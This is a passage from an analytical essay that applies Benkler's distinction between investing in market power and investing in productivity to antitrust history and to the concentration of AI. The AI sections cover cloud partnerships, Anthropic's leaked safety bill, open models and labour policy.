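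Railways had power over customers who had no alternative, even as average freight rates fell during these decades. They often charged farmers with only one line nearby more for a short journey than they charged for a longer one between cities where several lines competed. Congress banned the practice in 1887. Productivity did rise, but customers without an alternative were in a poor position to share in the gains.

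Other industries followed the railways. Between 1882 and 1889, producers of petroleum, whiskey and sugar combined in trusts to control prices. When some states and Congress tried to limit the trusts, corporate lawyers persuaded New Jersey to pass a law in 1889 that let companies do the same within a single corporation. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that the federal antitrust act did not apply to manufacturing, but judges later applied it to unions. Benkler cites estimates that courts issued more than 4,000 injunctions against labour between 1880 and 1930, and that by the 1920s these covered about a quarter of strikes.

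Courts also struck down laws on hours and pay because the laws interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to agree on terms. In *Structure and Legitimation in Capitalism*, Benkler argues that such decisions both settle who gets what and lead people to accept them. Lawyers accept the decisions because judges reason in ways the profession recognises, and lawyers who work in business and government spread that acceptance to everyone else. A miner who took the only job in town then appears to have made a free choice. This part of the theory explains why companies would bother with ideology when the law already favours them.

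But the courts did not always favour the companies. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up a holding company that had combined two competing railways, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific. The same two railways merged in 1970 with the Court's approval. By then lorries and cars had taken much of their business, so a merger gave them less power than it would have in 1904. Whether consolidation is mainly about power therefore depends on what alternatives customers have.

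### Can anyone tell them apart?

The case against Microsoft, one of Bar-Gill and Benkler's examples, shows how hard it can be to separate investment in power from investment in productivity within a single company. In the 1990s nearly all personal computers with Intel-compatible processors ran Microsoft's Windows. Netscape's web browser and the Java programming language threatened that position because they might let people write software that ran on any system. According to Equitable Growth's *Market power in the U.S. economy today*, antitrust enforcers acted to stop Microsoft from monopolising these operating systems through methods that included limiting the growth of Netscape's browser.

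Microsoft spent heavily on improving its browser, Internet Explorer, and gave it away. At the same time, it used its Windows licences to stop computer makers from removing the browser, and made deals with internet providers to keep Netscape out. In 2001 a federal appeals court judged each practice separately. It ruled that most of the licence restrictions and the exclusive deals were illegal, but giving the browser away was not. The court also allowed Microsoft to build its own version of Java because it was faster, even though programs written for it might not run on other systems. But Microsoft broke the law by misleading programmers into thinking that what they wrote with its Java tools would run on those systems.

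In the model's terms, Microsoft invested in technology and in misperceptions, and it also used contracts that the law would enforce. The court could separate many of the power-seeking parts from the rest, but it needed a long trial and extensive evidence. A rule that makes investments in both power and productivity more expensive defeats its purpose. If the law in the invented example also made the machine cost 5 more, the company would go back to fighting the union, because that would bring in 47.25, compared with 43 from buying the machine.

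Evans and Schmalensee argue that in industries where companies race to replace each other's products, the standard tests for predation (unfair attempts to drive out a rival) cannot distinguish practices that help consumers from practices that harm them. Schmalensee was Microsoft's economic witness at the trial, so he had a side in the dispute, but the difficulty is real. A free browser benefits users even as it hurts a company that depends on selling one.

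Bar-Gill and Benkler's other cases raise the same problem. Net neutrality rules, which internet providers oppose, stop them from charging websites for faster delivery. *Net Neutrality with Competing Internet Platforms*, by Bourreau, Kourandi and Valletti, models two competing providers and finds that such charges lead to more investment in networks and more new content. Total welfare rises, although the providers do not always gain. The model is of little use for a town with only one provider, but it does show that a company's position on a rule is poor evidence about the rule's effects, even when the company seems to be seeking power.

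*Platform Market Power* (Bamberger and Lobel, 2017) credits Uber and similar platforms with bringing competition to stagnant taxi markets, but raises concerns about what their growing dominance may do to customers and workers. In 2020 Uber and other gig companies made a large investment in law, spending about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors rather than employees. The measure did not improve their apps, though the companies argued that it preserved flexible work that drivers wanted.

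### How much market power does innovation need?

If innovators need rents, a government that removed all market power would remove their reason to innovate. Bar-Gill and Benkler accept that some market power may be necessary for innovation and long-term growth, but they say companies will often seek too much.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate. Say the monopolist earns $10 million a year from an old product and could earn $12 million from a new one. The new product is worth only an extra $2 million a year to the monopolist, but $12 million to an outsider who could take over the market. The monopolist has a stronger reason to innovate if it expects an outsider to do so first, because it then stands to lose the $10 million. Its incentive to innovate therefore depends heavily on whether it can keep outsiders away.

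In a model prompted by the Microsoft case, Cabral and Polak find that a company's dominance helps innovation only where patents and other intellectual property rights are strong. When one company becomes more dominant, its rivals cut their research by more than it expands its own, so total research falls. Less of the remaining research duplicates other work, and where rights are strong this gain outweighs the loss. Baker (2007) is more confident than many antitrust scholars that enforcement can encourage innovation, and argues that modern economics helps identify the conduct and industries where it is most likely to do so.

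Historical evidence also suggests that monopoly can lower productivity in existing factories. The Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* reviews several industries that lost their monopolies and reports that productivity often doubled within a few years. The monopolies had wasted inputs worth as much as 20 to 30 per cent of the value their industry added. This supports Benkler's view that power can leave everyone else worse off. It also complicates the division between companies and workers, because shareholders, managers and employees had all fought over the monopoly's rents. In Bar-Gill and Benkler's model, workers can invest in power too, and a union may prefer a larger share of a smaller surplus for the same reason a company may.

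### Does the theory explain too much?

Benkler's conference remarks include a claim that could be proved false, although his theory can seem impossible to disprove because it fits both innovation and obstruction by companies. He said that companies will systematically pursue productivity only when "grabbing becomes more expensive than growing", and that they invest more in it where power is harder to get. If governments made power harder to get in many industries and productivity did not improve, that would be evidence against the claim.

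Investing in power and investing in productivity both raise profits, so testing Benkler's explanation would require a way to identify power without relying on profits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *Is America Encouraging the Wrong Kind of Entrepreneurship?* points to rising profits and growing efforts to influence regulation, but acknowledges that there is no "smoking gun". It also cites a finding that workers' share of income fell most in industries where the top firms had gained the most market share. The economists who found this pattern, including David Autor, thought that more productive firms might simply be winning more of the market. Benkler would suspect power, but the pattern alone is consistent with either explanation.

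Some critics on the left have a different objection to theories that give law so large a role. LPE Project's *Is Capitalism a Thing?* argues that law alone can't explain why people use money to make more money, since they do it under many different legal arrangements. This objection applies less to Benkler than to some of his colleagues because he starts with dependence on markets and uses law to explain the form that dependence takes in a given place and time.

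Amy Kapczynski, who organised the 2018 Yale workshop with Benkler, discusses what such a theory should contain in *Beyond the Market* (2026). The article appeared in the same double issue of a law journal as Benkler's *Structure and Legitimation*. In the summary given in Deystone's introduction to the issue, *Law & Political Economy, or Legal Theory & Capitalism?*, Kapczynski argues that it is not enough to speak casually of law's "constitutive" power in the economy, and that scholars need a critical theory of capitalism like that of the philosopher Nancy Fraser. The introduction does not present the article as a reply to Benkler.

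Benkler agrees that a theory is needed but would not simply adopt Fraser's. Fraser argues that capitalism relies on things outside the market, such as unpaid care and the seizure of land and labour. Benkler and Syed call her analysis of that background groundbreaking, but object that inside the market she keeps the classical division between those who own the means of production and those who work for them. Under that division, a highly paid engineer who owns no part of a company is a worker like any other, whereas Benkler and Syed see the engineer's scarce skill as a source of power over both the employer and less skilled colleagues.

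## What does the argument imply about the concentration of AI in a few companies?

Benkler has published little about AI. His most direct statement is a May 2019 essay in *Nature*. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard centre for the study of the internet and society that he co-directs, reproduces the essay's main passages in *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*. Benkler accepted that companies must have a say in AI's future, but argued that they should no longer set the terms for studying AI's effects on society and judging them morally. He wanted governments to fund independent research and insist that companies share enough data for others to hold them to account.

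Facebook had just put $7.5 million into an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, and Amazon was paying for part of a US government research programme on fairness in AI. A company that funds the study of its own products can influence which questions researchers ask, even if it never interferes with their answers. The Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* quotes Benkler telling *Wired* the same year that government is an "indispensable counterweight to industry power".

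In April 2026, Benkler moderated a Harvard discussion with Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had left OpenAI. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI and the Concentration of Power*, Hitzig discussed how AI systems capture what workers know from experience, which may leave information, and power with it, in fewer hands. Benkler's role as moderator doesn't show that he shares this argument. His 2019 essay is about who studies and judges AI, so one has to apply his general theory to the question of who will own AI and profit from it.

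### Sorting what AI companies spend money on

Benkler's distinction between productivity and power gives a rough way to sort AI companies' investments. Most of them fall under both headings:

| Investment | Gain in productivity | Gain in power |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper models | Customers get more done for their money | A lead that lasts until rivals catch up |
| Computing capacity | Larger models and faster service | Rivals may run short of chips or electricity |
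| Distribution, such as default apps | Users need not search for a tool | Rivals find it harder to reach users |
| Influence over legislation | Clear rules make planning easier | Companies help to write their own limits |
| The message that one path is inevitable | Little | People stop asking for another path |

Computing capacity is the hardest to classify. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (US Federal Trade Commission staff, 2025) found that such deals required the AI companies to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. The deals gave the AI companies the computers they needed and the cloud companies a guaranteed customer and a stake in a possible rival.

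One way to separate the two gains is to ask what an investment would earn if rivals could buy the same thing on the same terms. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips. The purchase brings in $1.1 billion if rivals can still get all the chips they want, and $1.5 billion if it leaves them short. The company would buy the chips in either case, but in the second, $400 million of its $500 million profit comes from the shortage, which its managers may never have intended.

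A court has already restricted how Google can distribute its AI. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. His 2025 remedy also bars exclusive deals for Google's AI app, Gemini, though Google may still pay for placement. As in the Microsoft case, the judge could forbid the exclusive contracts without requiring changes to the product.

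The last row of the table is about ideology, and the evidence there is mixed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf takes a position close to Benkler's. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technology follows money and regulation changes which uses make money. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not present AI's future as inevitable either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. So he thinks people can choose how fast and how safely AI develops, but not whether its development continues.

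Amodei also says that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example works better for a company in the lead. His argument for safety is therefore also an argument for Anthropic to stay ahead, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to help regulate, and that it was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. This fits Benkler and Syed's point that investors in an uncertain technology want evidence of large future profits. But a big market does not guarantee big margins, since competition could leave most of the gains with customers.

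### The bill that Anthropic wrote

In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. AI companies could pay outside evaluators of their models, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, including those on public disclosure and incident reporting.

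Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft told the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. However, Hashim finds the draft better than the FRONTIER Act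 on company security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. He said Anthropic would revise the part that overrides state law, which he called "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length defending a meaningful role for the courts because the government could abuse a power to halt models. He also said the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever does. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, objects that a government facing a dangerous model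 must be able to block it and argue afterwards, and he suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first.

The instruction to the court to count only the harms of blocking is the best evidence that this is an investment in power, because it is hard to see how it makes anyone safer. Setting weak standards in a federal statute while overriding stronger state laws would also make alternatives harder to adopt later, much as early investment in one kind of robot does.

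Other facts fit less well. The draft would protect every leading AI developer, so it would not help Anthropic take customers from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also had reason to fear arbitrary orders. Hashim calls the company the target of a "capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz says the government had already blocked a model, Fable 5, in an ad hoc way. A company in that position might want a judge involved even if it had no interest in dominating its market.

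Strict rules can benefit a large company too. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent at one that earns $50 million. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November was tougher than the leaked draft, with evaluators based inside AI companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A critic could call the leaked draft self-serving because it was weak, and the November proposal self-serving because it would burden small rivals. Someone using Benkler's theory has to look at particular clauses and ask who would bear the cost, to avoid explaining every proposal this way. If small developers are exempt, for instance, the complaint about burdening them loses most of its force.

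Money spent on influence may also have no effect. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, and that Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

### Does AI itself favour central control?

The main rival explanation is that AI makes central control more efficient, which does not depend on a struggle for power. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue for it in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that nobody can plan an economy from the centre, because much of the knowledge a planner needs is in the heads of people on the spot. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but a distant executive does not. AI can turn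 such knowledge into data that a head office can own and copy, and it lets the office process far more of it.

Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. A manager who owns the café has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because the café would still be there if the manager fell out with headquarters. If headquarters owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them better. When only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the manager should own the café as well. Once software can record that knowledge and pass it on, central ownership may create more value. If all the managers are alike, it is sure to do so when

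λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ is how many times as valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. N is the number of cafés, and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. α is the fraction of that effort's value that managers could obtain without headquarters. In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.2 and headquarters can keep track of 50, coordination must make effort about 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

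Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence in retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to decide when its shops should bake and when they should hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of this happened before today's AI, and Thelen found that American antitrust law had favoured retail chains long before computers arrived. The figures therefore fit Benkler's explanation as well.

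The chapter also mainly explains why companies that use AI might grow, rather than how many companies make AI. A café chain might drive out independent cafés even if dozens of companies sold AI, and a million independent cafés might survive but pay high prices to just three AI companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the same reasoning can favor smaller companies when headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer. An independent café could then rent much of the expertise that used to require a chain.

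The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Benkler's theory, applied to AI | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig |
|---|---|---|
| Where control should centralise most | Where law and contracts leave people few alternatives | Where local decisions depend on one another and software can capture local knowledge |
| What happens to output | It may rise or fall | It rises |
| Countries with the same AI | They diverge with their institutions | They move the same way unless law or preference prevents it |

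Much of the difference comes from the model's assumption that the parties decide together who owns what before anyone invests, which gives them reason to pick the arrangement that creates the most value. Farrell's criticism of *Coase's Penguin* applies here too. A head office that can record a manager's work without asking may take control even when this reduces total value, because its own share grows. A researcher could test this by following companies that use AI to take decisions away from local managers. A rise in output per worker would favour Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, while a rise in profits without one, together with a fall in managers' pay, would favour Benkler.

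The two sides agree more than they differ about workers. Both imply that people lose bargaining power, or what Benkler and Syed call withholding power, when an employer can copy what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect concentrated wealth to bring political influence, and they accept that competition law or rules on data could keep control dispersed. But they describe law as a limit on what efficiency would otherwise favour. Benkler sees law as involved from the start, since someone had to decide that recordings of a manager's work belong to the company.

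### Will cheap and open models prevent it?

Two trends make it less likely that a few companies can keep AI to themselves. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed models sold to the public, and the cost of a given level of performance has been falling fast. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, for example, work that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two.

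These are strong reasons to doubt that any company can keep charging high prices for the same level of performance. But a downloaded model still has to run somewhere, so who controls computing capacity is a separate question. A hospital that uses an open model may rent the chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Demand for chips can also rise even as AI prices fall, if people use AI far more or move to newer, more demanding models. And the companies that release open models can stop releasing them.

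These trends also don't show who controls customers. A law firm that has connected its files to one company's AI and trained its staff to use it may keep using it even when a cheaper model does equally well on a test. The internet that Benkler wrote about in 2006 is a precedent, since cheap computers did not stop Facebook and other platforms from gaining power over their users. Prices after an open model catches up would be better evidence. If the leading companies have to cut their prices to roughly what the model costs to run, they have little power over customers, but if they can keep high margins without a better product, customers are staying for some reason other than quality.

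### Would it help to build AI that assists workers?

Benkler pointed to a German focus on robots that work alongside people as one path automation could take, and Acemoglu and Johnson argue for a similar approach to technology in general in *Power and Progress*. AI can work this way. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best became slightly faster and slightly less accurate.

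The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it captured workers' knowledge while helping them. The choice between assisting and replacing workers is therefore too simple. New agents could do better work sooner, but the experienced agents' skill became less scarce. Whether experienced agents are paid for what the software learned from them, or lose their jobs to cheaper beginners, depends on the bargaining power that Benkler writes about.

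Early evidence suggests that AI's effect on jobs depends on how it is used. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, mainly where AI tended to automate work rather than assist with it. Dauth and colleagues had found that robots in Germany also hurt mainly the young. Neither study shows why employers used the technology as they did, so they do not establish whether stronger unions would have led to a different choice.

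### Benkler's programme, applied to AI

In his post on law and capitalism, Benkler proposes a programme of reform. Its precondition is opposition to subordination by race, gender and immigration status. He also wants stronger labour, more public provision and economic management under popular control, partial decommodification of basic needs, and more cooperative production. He does not apply the programme to AI there, but each part has a plausible counterpart for AI.

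**Stronger labour** would give workers a say in how employers introduce AI and record work. Hollywood's writers won something like this in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. Studios may not require them to use AI, and must tell them when AI generated any material they are given. Screenwriters had a strong union and were hard to replace. Customer-support agents seldom have either advantage, so they would probably need help from the law.

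**Public provision** could include computers for universities to train and test models. In 2024 the United States began a pilot of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, with contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The pilot widens access to computing power, but it relies on the companies whose influence over research worried Benkler in 2019. A public system that bought its own chips would be more independent but cost taxpayers more.

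Benkler's **partial decommodification** concerns basic needs. Someone whose healthcare does not depend on a job can more easily refuse to train the software that will replace them. This remedy works even if nobody can predict what AI will do next. It also differs from the basic income that many people in technology favour. In 2018 Benkler complained that supporters of a basic income had increasingly accepted that robots were bound to cause unemployment. A payment financed by AI profits could likewise let the companies decide how the technology develops.

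Cost is a problem for cooperative production. Open-weight models are less cooperative than Linux, because companies usually train them and then give them away, and users have no vote on the next version. A cooperative could more realistically adapt an open model with its members' data. A group of translators might do this and share the income, provided they could still afford the computing power.

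Such a programme might slow innovation. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and investors would invest less if they expected public competition or strong unions to limit their profits. Benkler can reply that companies invest more in productivity when power is harder to get, as his model with Bar-Gill implies. But that reply works only for measures that reduce the profits from power without reducing those from innovation, and a cheap public rival might reduce both. People also disagree about whether slower progress in AI would be a loss. Amodei himself wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He is referring to the most dangerous advances, though, and a shortage of investment would also delay useful work in medicine.

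The programme could also move power from companies to the state. Benkler takes this danger seriously. In 2018 he called the American socialists' plan to nationalise "strategic industries" old-fashioned, and criticised supporters of a government job guarantee for ignoring how bureaucracy and politics fail. He proposes popular accountability as a safeguard but does not specify how it would work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention citizens' assemblies, which could advise on broad rules but could hardly decide within hours whether to shut down a model. A government with the power to shut down models that quickly could use it to protect the public from a dangerous system or to punish a company it dislikes. Even Mowshowitz, who wants officials to be able to block a model first and argue about it later, wants companies to be able to challenge the order quickly in court.
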